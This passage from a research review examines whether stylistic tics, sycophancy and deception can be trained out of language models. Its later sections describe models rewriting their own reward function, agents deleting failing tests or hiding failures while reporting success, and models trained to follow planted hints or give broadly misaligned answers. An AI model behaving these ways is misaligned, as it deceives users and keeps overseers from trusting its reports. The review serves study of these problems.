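Peng and colleagues tried to separate useful contrasts from empty ones. They classed a contrast as needed if the context raised the rejected idea and rejecting it told the reader something new. Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied these rules to 307 examples from five commercial models, and the researchers audited its labels. About 46% of the contrasts were needed, 53% were correct but unnecessary, and 1% were wrong. In a small sample of 33 human examples, 64% were needed. The five models used the template 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as the human texts did, so many contrasts could be cut,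 but banning the template would remove almost as many needed contrasts as unnecessary ones.

Readers don't agree on which contrasts are bad, either. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. A search for the phrase makes virtually no mistakes. Two of the researchers then marked the uses that annoyed them, without knowing where each came from. In papers from 2026, one marked 11.5% of uses and the other 8.3%. Of the 116 uses that at least one of them marked, both marked only 13. A judge trained on one reader's labels would therefore penalize many sentences that the other reader found acceptable.

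### Blocking the template while a model writes

Paech and colleagues found the contrast template 6.3 times as often in some models' writing as in human writing. Models overuse the name "Elara" by a much larger factor, but removing that name doesn't make a story worse, whereas people use contrasts often and for good reasons.

The Antislop paper tested whether its sampler, which backs up and tries again when a banned string appears, could block the whole family of "not X, but Y" sentences. As the model wrote, the sampler checked the full text against several combined regular expressions for the family. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model that overused these sentences, the rate fell to 0.00 matches per 1,000 characters.

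Text with zero matches can still contain contrasts, because the sampler blocks only what its expressions describe. A model could, for example, write "A course? No. A journey." if none of them covered that form. If the researchers counted matches with the same expressions they used for blocking, a working sampler was bound to score zero, even though a reader might have found contrasts in the text.

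Paech and colleagues also remark that these forms are "difficult to unlearn post hoc", though they didn't try to train the template out in this experiment. Their training method, FTPO, suggests one reason, since it penalizes the first token of a banned string. The first token of "Elara" appears almost only when the model is about to write the name. But the first token of "It's not a course, it's a journey" is "It" or "not", which also begins many harmless phrases, so the penalty would discourage those too.

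### Em dashes and contrasts in recent models

The em dash is a good comparison for the template because it is a single character. Readers came to treat both as signs of machine writing at about the same time.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models from five companies. Instructions to write plain prose eliminated nearly all headings, bullet points and similar formatting, but em dashes persisted. Some models kept using them even when told not to. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still wrote about seven per 1,000 words in long texts, while Llama models used none. So a fixed string can survive an instruction, even though a program could delete every instance of it.

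Some newer models rarely use em dashes. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles on the same topics by nine models. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers but used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as the human writers but used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often.

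Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5 to its analysis. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model's em dashes were down 99%. The analysis still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that the model used at least twice as often as human writers.

GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with fixed strings being easier to train away than patterns. But Graphite measured only the finished articles, so the cause is uncertain. The companies may have worked hard on the em dash, which had become notorious, and left contrasts alone. Removing the dash can also leave the contrast in place. In *Metannoying*, an essay on the template, Robbins gives the example "The real issue isn't technical — it's cultural", which would make the same contrast with a semicolon.

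Habits also change from one model version to the next. Druck found about 3,700 overused words and phrases in GPT-6 Astra's articles, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the two models shared only 45% of them. Some of the new ones may have replaced old ones. Others are probably unrelated to any penalty, since new training data would also produce new habits.

Zamaraeva and colleagues tracked several forms of contrast. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 to 0.99 in papers from 2026, while "instead of" fell from 0.17 to 0.11. Most of the new uses of "rather than" therefore didn't replace "instead of".

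They also had OpenAI models write papers from real titles and abstracts, then revise them in response to a review. The table shows how often two forms appeared per 1,000 words in papers by the model they call GPT-6-sol.

| Source of titles | Version | "rather than" | "X, not Y" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | First draft | 1.98 | 1.23 | 3.21 |
| 2019 papers | Revised | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.61 |
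| 2026 papers | First draft | 2.24 | 1.42 | 3.66 |
| 2026 papers | Revised | 1.89 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

The two forms together became more common after revision, but a developer who counted only "rather than" would think the habit had declined. Zamaraeva and colleagues take this as a sign that if one phrase were suppressed, another would take over its function.

The evidence for that is indirect, because the review was about methods and evidence, and nobody had penalized "rather than" or asked the model to avoid it. In a comparison of individual sentences, another contrast seldom replaced a deleted "rather than", so most of the added contrasts must have appeared elsewhere in the papers.

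### Rewards that favor contrasts

Other parts of training may reward the template and so counteract a penalty on it. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied collections of paired responses in which people had marked the one they preferred. Among responses of similar length, those containing "rather than" had 37% higher odds of being preferred in one collection and 24% higher odds in another. This is only a correlation, since responses with the phrase may also have been better in other ways.

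They then took sentences containing a "rather than" clause and replaced the clause with a neutral one of the same length. All four reward models they tested, which score responses during training, gave the original sentences higher scores on average. For three of the four, the clause raised the score more in sentences that had annoyed one of the two readers.

Peng and colleagues found a similar preference in Mandarin. When a contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher than the reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons. One of the other two favored the reordered version. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol to compare answers with and without the rejected idea. Both leaned towards keeping the contrast, about equally whether or not it was needed, so neither would be much use as a judge for removing only the unnecessary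 contrasts, at least with these instructions.

Models may also learn the contrast along with a trait that developers want. In an older dataset, models had been randomly instructed to be either honest or helpful. The honesty instruction raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, but lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that models use contrasts to show caution, by naming a stronger claim that they don't make, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". A model that has learned to sound careful might still make such contrasts in other words after one phrase is penalized.

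It is less clear which stage of training creates the habit. Peng and colleagues found that five families of open models used the Mandarin template more after fine-tuning on example answers than before. In the two families with a DPO version, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the rate rose again after DPO. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write English papers, they saw no sign that DPO made "rather than" more common. The languages and tasks differ, and the open models used the contrasts much less than commercial ones did, so neither result explains the high rates in commercial models.

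### Training the template out

Boggia's attempts to train the template out of a model produced the most direct evidence on whether such patterns are hard to remove, and much of it suggests they are not. The experiments used pairs of Italian texts with the same content, one emphatic and one plain.

The first attempt used DPO with 570 pairs. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but it used the template more often in new texts, with the rate rising from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. The second attempt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 797 plain texts, which cut the rate by about 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7.

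Fine-tuning on plain texts teaches the model what to write without using a penalty, so the developer doesn't need to find every emphatic wording. That may be why it worked here, though the two attempts used different numbers of examples, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

The second attempt stored its changes in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights whose strength a developer can adjust. Boggia tested five strengths on six prompts, with six texts per prompt. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

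| Adapter strength | Oratory | Promotional | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Human writers use the template about 14 times per 10,000 words in Italian oratory and about 12 times in argument. At a strength of 0.75, the model's arguments were close to the human rate, but its speeches no longer used the template, so one setting doesn't suit every kind of text. The increase in the template's use in promotional writing at 0.25 may be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from only 12 texts.

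The full 98% reduction probably went too far. If about 18% of the original matches were ordinary contrasts, as in Boggia's check of the Italian detector on model text, a cut that large must have removed most of those too. Boggia read some of the outputs and found them coherent, but didn't measure whether they kept their meaning. The detector may also have missed contrasts in other forms. Even so, a small amount of training nearly eliminated the standard forms from outputs for new prompts, so the changes weren't limited to the training sentences.

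Instructions also worked fairly well. Boggia asked Claude models of three sizes to write affirmatively and avoid several forms of the template. The template's rate fell by 72% in speeches, 70% in arguments and 48% in promotional texts, though the last drop could easily have been due to chance. The two larger models stopped using the template altogether, while the smallest used it about half as often as before.

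### The goblins in ChatGPT

Training can also make a word habitual by accidentally rewarding it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

The company first noticed this in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of such creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

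ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had intended the reward to favor metaphors about these creatures.

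The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions rose in samples with those instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion in samples without them, though from a lower starting point. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop may have added to this. Some of the model's own outputs became examples for later fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

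The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs appeared as well, but most of them were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but goblins and gremlins appeared in its outputs even more than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex.

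The reward behind the "goblin" habit favored a kind of metaphor, so a ban on the word would still have allowed a playful "gremlin" or "raccoon". The habit was unusually easy to find for a pattern, because it relied on a few nouns. A text search for "goblin" could count it, trace it to one personality and help find the reward responsible. The contrast template has no such nouns to search for.

Searching for nouns also catches legitimate uses. A filter that removes every text containing the word "frog" would mostly remove texts about frogs, and goblins can belong in a fantasy story. To remove only the unwanted creatures, someone would have to judge whether each one belonged in its text.

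OpenAI's account also leaves unclear why so many creatures appeared together. The reward may have favored each of them directly, or a reward for goblins may have carried over to trolls because the model represents them in similar ways. The account gives no figures for a model trained after the fixes, so it doesn't show whether the fixes worked or whether another habit replaced the goblins. But removing the faulty reward has an advantage over penalizing words, because it stops encouraging every creature the reward favored, including those nobody had listed.

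### Telling a model not to mention something

The instruction in Codex had to name goblins to forbid them. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested whether such an instruction leaves traces of the forbidden idea in the text. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people found it hard to stop thinking of a white bear when they tried.

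They used 17 concepts and 136 writing tasks. In one task, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an Arctic environment. They gave the prompt alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They also tried a ban that described the animal without naming it.

The concept's name or a synonym appeared in 10% of texts when the prompt didn't mention the concept, and in none when the prompt forbade it. However, according to the methods section, the analyses of forbidden concepts exclude any text that mentioned the concept. If this count also excluded those texts, it would be zero whether or not the instructions kept the words out.

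The texts that avoided the words were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts from prompts that never raised it. When the model had to avoid mentioning self-harm, for instance, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The average difference in similarity was only 0.012, with an effect size of $d = 0.23$. Here $d$ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

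$$d = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

If the differences are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.23 means that the text with the ban was closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs, a small shift from the 50% expected if the ban had no effect. The ban that only described the concept had a similar effect ($d = 0.19$).

Ramnauth and Scassellati could also detect the forbidden concept in the model's internal activations. This is unsurprising when the prompt names the concept, and a model probably needs some representation of a white bear to avoid writing about one. Overall, the concept was easier to detect when the prompt asked for it than when it forbade it, so the ban didn't make the model represent the concept more strongly than a request would.

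These results concern prompting and may not apply to training. The instruction puts the words "white bear" in the model's input, which could be enough to pull the text towards related ideas. A model trained to avoid white bears wouldn't have that instruction in its input. But training would change its weights, which could make related ideas more or less likely, depending on how the training carries over to them.

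## Flattery and agreement with the user

Researchers call both flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy, a model's tendency to accommodate users' beliefs and preferences at the expense of sound judgment. Unlike the contrast template, sycophancy has no standard sentence form. It may also be several separate behaviors, in which case training against one could leave the others unchanged, even if the training covered many wordings.

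### Five forms of sycophancy

Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics cure colds, so I slipped some into my flatmate's tea. How do I get him to stop overreacting?" The model replies, "Great question! Antibiotics do clear up a cold, and you were only looking out for him. Pick a calm moment and explain that there's nothing to be upset about."

A filter that deletes "Great question!" removes only the praise. The model still agrees with the false claim that antibiotics work on colds, approves of drugging someone without his knowledge, and accepts the premise that he is overreacting. Sycophancy can also appear later in a conversation, for example if the model corrects the claim about antibiotics but withdraws the correction when the user asks "Are you sure?"

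| Form | In the example | What a judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great question!" | How good the question is |
| Agreeing with a false claim | Antibiotics cure colds | The facts |
| Giving up a correct answer | Withdrawing the correction | The facts, and whether the user offered new evidence |
| Approving of the user's conduct | "You were only looking out for him" | What the user did and how it affected others |
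| Accepting a mistaken premise | The flatmate is overreacting | What the question takes for granted |

A text search can find "Great question!", but most praise is harder to assess. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) classifies praise as excessive based on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. On moral reasoning tasks, the rate of excessive praise was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

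### Sycophancy in personal advice

Most tests of sycophancy compare a model's answer with a known fact. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain.

Eight models answered 3,027 personal questions that people had also answered. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed each of four behaviors. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

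| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the question's framing | 90% | 60% |

The human rates are included for comparison and are not a target. People accepted the framing of most questions, presumably because most were framed reasonably. Hedging can also be ordinary politeness.

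Cheng and colleagues measured a fifth behavior, approval of the user's conduct, using 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit users blamed the person, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". When the models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared an average of 44% of the people Reddit users had blamed, ranging from 18% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 65% for Llama-3-8B.

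Reddit's verdicts may be wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a later version of the benchmark that includes pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that sides with whoever is asking will contradict itself on such a pair, whichever party is right.

The behaviors also differed in how easily instructions could remove them. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid each behavior, all four scores on the personal questions fell. But when they read the answers, they found that the model often challenged a question's framing only superficially. Comforting remarks and hedges, which have more stock wordings, were easier to remove. "Might help" appeared in 37% of GPT-4o's answers, while no such phrase marks an answer that accepts a mistaken premise. This fits the idea that behaviors with recognizable wordings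 are easier to suppress, although the researchers tested instructions rather than training.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT, and GPT-4o was among the most. An earlier test of factual sycophancy ranked them in the opposite order, which suggests that a model's tendency to agree with false claims is a poor predictor of how sycophantic its advice will be. However, part of Gemini's good result may come from a general tendency to blame people, because it also blamed 47% of those Reddit had judged not at fault.

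### One behavior or several

Training against praise might also reduce agreement if both came from the same internal mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared mechanism using short exchanges about arithmetic and simple facts. They varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise, and used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user gave no opinion.

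For each behavior, they calculated a direction from the model's average activations, as is done for a persona vector. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one had almost the same direction (0.99). By layer 25, their similarity had dropped to 0.07. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

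Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each direction to the model's activations as it wrote. Adding the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed each of the other two behaviors by no more than about 1 point on average. The praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. The behaviors separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and another behavior by up to 7.9.

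These experiments have two weaknesses for a developer who wants to suppress sycophancy. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims in the controlled tests, so the researchers mostly showed that they could add either false agreement or praise without adding the other. Removing one without the other might be harder. The praise was also artificial, made up of inserted remarks such as "You are fantastic" that counted as sycophantic whether or not the user deserved them, so the praise direction may represent praise in general rather than just undeserved praise.

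The persona vector for sycophancy changed the whole trait at once, which is compatible with different sycophantic behaviors having separate directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a vector built from mixed examples can overlap with several directions and so change several behaviors together.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found both separate and shared structure. They instructed a model to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were so alike that AI judges could identify the motive from the text only about 58% of the time, but a simple classifier using the model's activations made no mistakes from layer 14 onwards. Some of that accuracy is unsurprising because the instructions differed, but it was still 96.7% when the motive was suggested only by the situation.

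All three kinds of agreement nevertheless shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller components. Adding a few of the main directions to a neutral model reproduced most of the approval-seeking behavior. But deleting them from an already sycophantic model changed its output by less than 7%, because the model also held the information elsewhere. A few directions can therefore be enough to produce a behavior without being necessary for it.

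Different forms of sycophancy also seem to arise at different stages of training. According to earlier work cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), giving up a correct answer when challenged without a reason is largely absent from models trained only to predict text, and appears after the later training that turns them into assistants. Deferring to an opinion stated in the prompt doesn't follow this pattern.

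Models may defer to false claims for reasons other than pleasing the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. They always added that only factual accuracy counted. A false claim from the user shifted the answers by similar amounts in both cases. The same claim shifted them much more when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to information in the prompt, whoever supplies it. There is little reason to expect that penalizing flattering remarks would correct this.

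### Training against one form and testing another

In an influential early attempt to train sycophancy away, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on claims such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment", without using a penalty. In each prompt, a supposed professor agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and the model learned to give the correct answer regardless. Wei and colleagues dropped any claim the model couldn't judge by itself, because the correct answers would have looked random to it.

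The training included no questions of opinion and no mathematics. After 1,000 steps, the models nevertheless repeated users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often, and the larger models stopped agreeing with users about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

The training therefore carried over to new subjects. But both tests measured agreement with a stated opinion, and the models answered by choosing "(A)" or "(B)", so the results provide little evidence about praise or free-text replies.

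In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether sycophancy can lead to more serious misconduct. They trained models in a series of settings that rewarded exploiting flaws in the task, beginning with political sycophancy. In a small share of trials, models trained on the whole series rewrote their own reward function. Retraining them not to exploit the early settings made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

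Shapira and colleagues provide a more precise comparison between forms, although they deleted weights instead of training them. They collected 512 cases in which a model gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on these sycophantic answers, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

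A large positive value means deleting the weight should make the sycophantic answers less likely. Shapira and colleagues set aside the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then deleted the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest values, out of billions. Performance on most general tests barely changed.

The table shows the results in percent. The first five rows give the share of correct answers that the model gave up. The last three measure other forms of sycophancy.

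| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same wordings as in the 512 cases | 57.4 to 37.5 | 51.3 to 29.4 |
| Close paraphrases | 57.6 to 40.3 | 50.6 to 27.9 |
| More natural wordings | 54.2 to 35.7 | 53.5 to 31.6 |
| New challenges to a correct answer | 84.7 to 48.6 | 38.1 to 14.8 |
| An argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 to 55.4 | 72.1 to 45.5 |
| Overly positive feedback on users' work | 49.4 to 49.9 | 42.2 to 47.9 |
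| Social sycophancy on open questions (ELEPHANT) | 93.7 to 92.7 | 96.3 to 94.7 |
| Reversing a moral verdict under pressure | 33.0 to 28.0 | 54.0 to 52.0 |

Deference fell by almost as much on new wordings as on the original ones, but this reduction carried over little or not at all to praise or social sycophancy. The small changes in the last three rows may be noise, since deleting random weights raised the feedback score by about 5 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen.

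This evidence suggests that varied wording is less of an obstacle than varied forms. But in the deference tests, only the user's wording varied. The model answered with a single letter, so the tests don't show whether suppressing some ways of expressing agreement would also suppress others. The 512 cases also included both suggestions and challenges, so the experiment doesn't test whether suppression carries over between agreeing with a false claim and giving up a correct answer.

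Instructions sometimes had a broader effect. A system prompt against sycophancy lowered Llama's deference from 57.4% to 21.8% and its overly positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3%, but did not lower its score on ELEPHANT's open questions. It also cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57.0% to 35.9%. A single instruction can therefore reduce both praise and deference, even if the two rely on different weights.

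Another approach is to train against several forms at once. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, used examples of models adopting a user's error and of models retracting a correct answer. They report that truthfulness improved by between 31.9% and 46.4% across the two forms. Because the training included both, it is unclear from these results how much truthfulness would have improved on either form without examples of it.

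Developers could also try filtering sycophantic examples out of the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. Removing up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect on sycophantic agreement, although the same filtering method worked against other behaviors. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from small differences between preferred and rejected responses across many pairs that look harmless.

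Most sycophancy probably develops before models are trained on preference data, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training, including OLMo 3, and traced most of their sycophancy to pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning. Sycophancy could still increase during DPO.

### Overcorrection

A model can also learn to resist users too much. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate two reasons for changing an answer, a user's objection and new evidence. A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but it should change its answer if it has credited Max Bruch's first violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and the user supplies a reference note naming Bruch.

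One study used DPO to train four small models to resist unsupported objections, on four sets of questions each. In 12 of the 16 cases the models gave in less often, but in 9 of those 12 they also became less willing to accept real evidence in at least one of two tests. In one of the worst cases, on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted corrections about 50 points less often. On questions about obscure facts, the same model improved in both respects, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

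All four failures were in Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training and did so more often afterward. Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of the 16 cases the models still failed to improve at both.

Agreement with users may be hard to remove because it partly shares weights with the ability to accept correct information. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their weight selection using claims from reliable sources instead of users, 30% to 39% of the chosen weights were the same. Deleting the original set also made the models less responsive to correct information from experts and textbooks. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct. A test that used only false claims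 would have made Opus 5 look much better than it was, because it would have missed the correct suggestions that Opus 5 rejected.

Overcorrection also affects moral advice. When Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct and even critical advice, Llama 4 Scout cleared only 8% of the people Reddit had blamed, down from 34%, but it also blamed 77% of those Reddit had cleared, up from 38%. The request mostly made the model harsher rather than better at telling the cases apart.

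Balanced training data can discourage shortcuts such as always disagreeing with the user. For each fact in its DPO data, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes one user who is wrong and one who is right, so a model that always disagrees fails half of the examples. This balance is harder to arrange for praise, because someone has to judge whether the work deserves it.

### The GPT-4o update and later figures

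In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began reaching ChatGPT users on April 24. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, so a ban on compliments would have missed most of the sycophantic behavior.

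OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings could reward flattery without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test that tracked sycophancy. It has since added such tests to its release process.

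Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

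These figures combine several forms of flattery and agreement. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It didn't test whether Claude agreed with false claims. A combined rate can hide a form that training hasn't reduced. If 30% of replies contained undeserved praise and a different 10% accepted a mistaken premise, eliminating the praise would cut the total from 40% to 10% without changing how often the model accepted mistaken premises.

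Anthropic then trained new models on invented conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had most often led Claude to give in. Another copy of Claude graded the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance and a lower rate across the other subjects. In this test, the models had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic, so these rates can't be compared with the 9% and 25% from ordinary use.

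Anthropic says the improvement on relationship guidance generalized to other subjects. But it doesn't claim to know how much of this the new training data caused, because much else changed between the models. Even if the improvement did carry over between subjects, the combined score doesn't show which forms of sycophancy declined. Claude models also did the grading in both training and measurement, so the measured rate would miss any form they consistently overlook.

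## Deception and broad misalignment

Deception is even harder to specify than flattery because it depends on what the model believed and what it wanted the user to believe, and the text of a reply doesn't directly show either.

### The same words can be honest or deceptive

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) to repair a login page and test it. The job could end in several ways.

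| What the agent did | What it reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests, and all passed | "All the tests pass." | Honest |
| Ran an outdated copy of the tests by accident | "All the tests pass." | Mistaken |
| Never ran the tests | "All the tests pass." | A lie |
| Deleted the one test that failed | "All the tests pass." | True but misleading |
| Saw a test fail and hid it | "I've rewritten the login page." | Deceptive by omission |

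The first four reports are the same sentence, so penalizing it would discourage the honest report as much as the lie. The last report contains no false statement. A judge who reads the agent's log as well as its report can tell whether the tests ran, but may not be able to tell whether the agent used the outdated copy by accident.

The probability of flattery was a sum over all the replies that would count as flattery for a given prompt. The same sum for deception needs two more quantities, the model's beliefs $b$ and its aims $g$:

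$$p(\text{deception} \mid x) = \sum_{s \in D(x,\, b,\, g)} \pi(s \mid x)$$

A developer can read the prompt $x$ and the reply $s$ but has to infer $b$ and $g$. The developer can estimate a belief by asking the model the same question when it has no reason to lie, or by reading its activations, as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector does. Both methods make mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit those mistakes.

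Some experiments avoid this difficulty by training models to misbehave in ways that are easier to score, and then trying to undo the training.

### A cheating model and a broadly misaligned one

He and colleagues did this with their two misbehaving models, a cheating model that follows planted hints and a model trained on insecure code, both mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the cheating model on 2,000 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 80% of which included a hint naming a wrong option. The example responses start with normal reasoning, then mention the hint, state a decision to follow it, and end with the wrong option.

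The exploit rate measures cheating as the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a cue but gets wrong with one, by switching to the planted option. The original GPT-OSS had an exploit rate of 26.1%, because ordinary models also rely somewhat on hints. Training raised it to 70.3%.

The broadly misaligned model was trained on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found that such training can lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values, and He and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 30 as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose from 1.5% in the original model to 29.5% after training.

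To correct the cheating model, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broadly misaligned model had no cue to target, so they used 500 general questions, on subjects such as reporting tax fraud, with responsible answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answers, gradient ascent on the bad ones, and GRPO. They also introduced Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL).

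### How PEARL works

Once most of a model's answers are good, the samples in a GRPO group score about the same, so the model learns little from them. It also gets no practice at recovering from a bad start. This matters because Qi and colleagues found that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, so a model that starts badly may continue that way.

PEARL supplies the bad starts in three phases:

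1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each training prompt, and a judge keeps the bad ones. For the broadly misaligned model, this left a median of four bad answers per prompt.
2. The model can then have a short round of SFT on good answers. This phase is optional.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt from three starting points. One is the prompt alone. The other two add the beginning of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random place, and the model has to continue from there.

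In the cheating task, the added beginning might break off just after the model notices a hint that the answer is (E). The continuation scores +1 if it reaches the right answer and −1 if it gives (E). PEARL discards continuations that end in any other wrong answer, so it can't reward a model for guessing at random.

The score covers only the continuation, and so does the training, which means the model never learns to write the bad beginning. PEARL converts each score $r^{(i)}$ into an advantage, which sets how strongly to reinforce or penalize that continuation:

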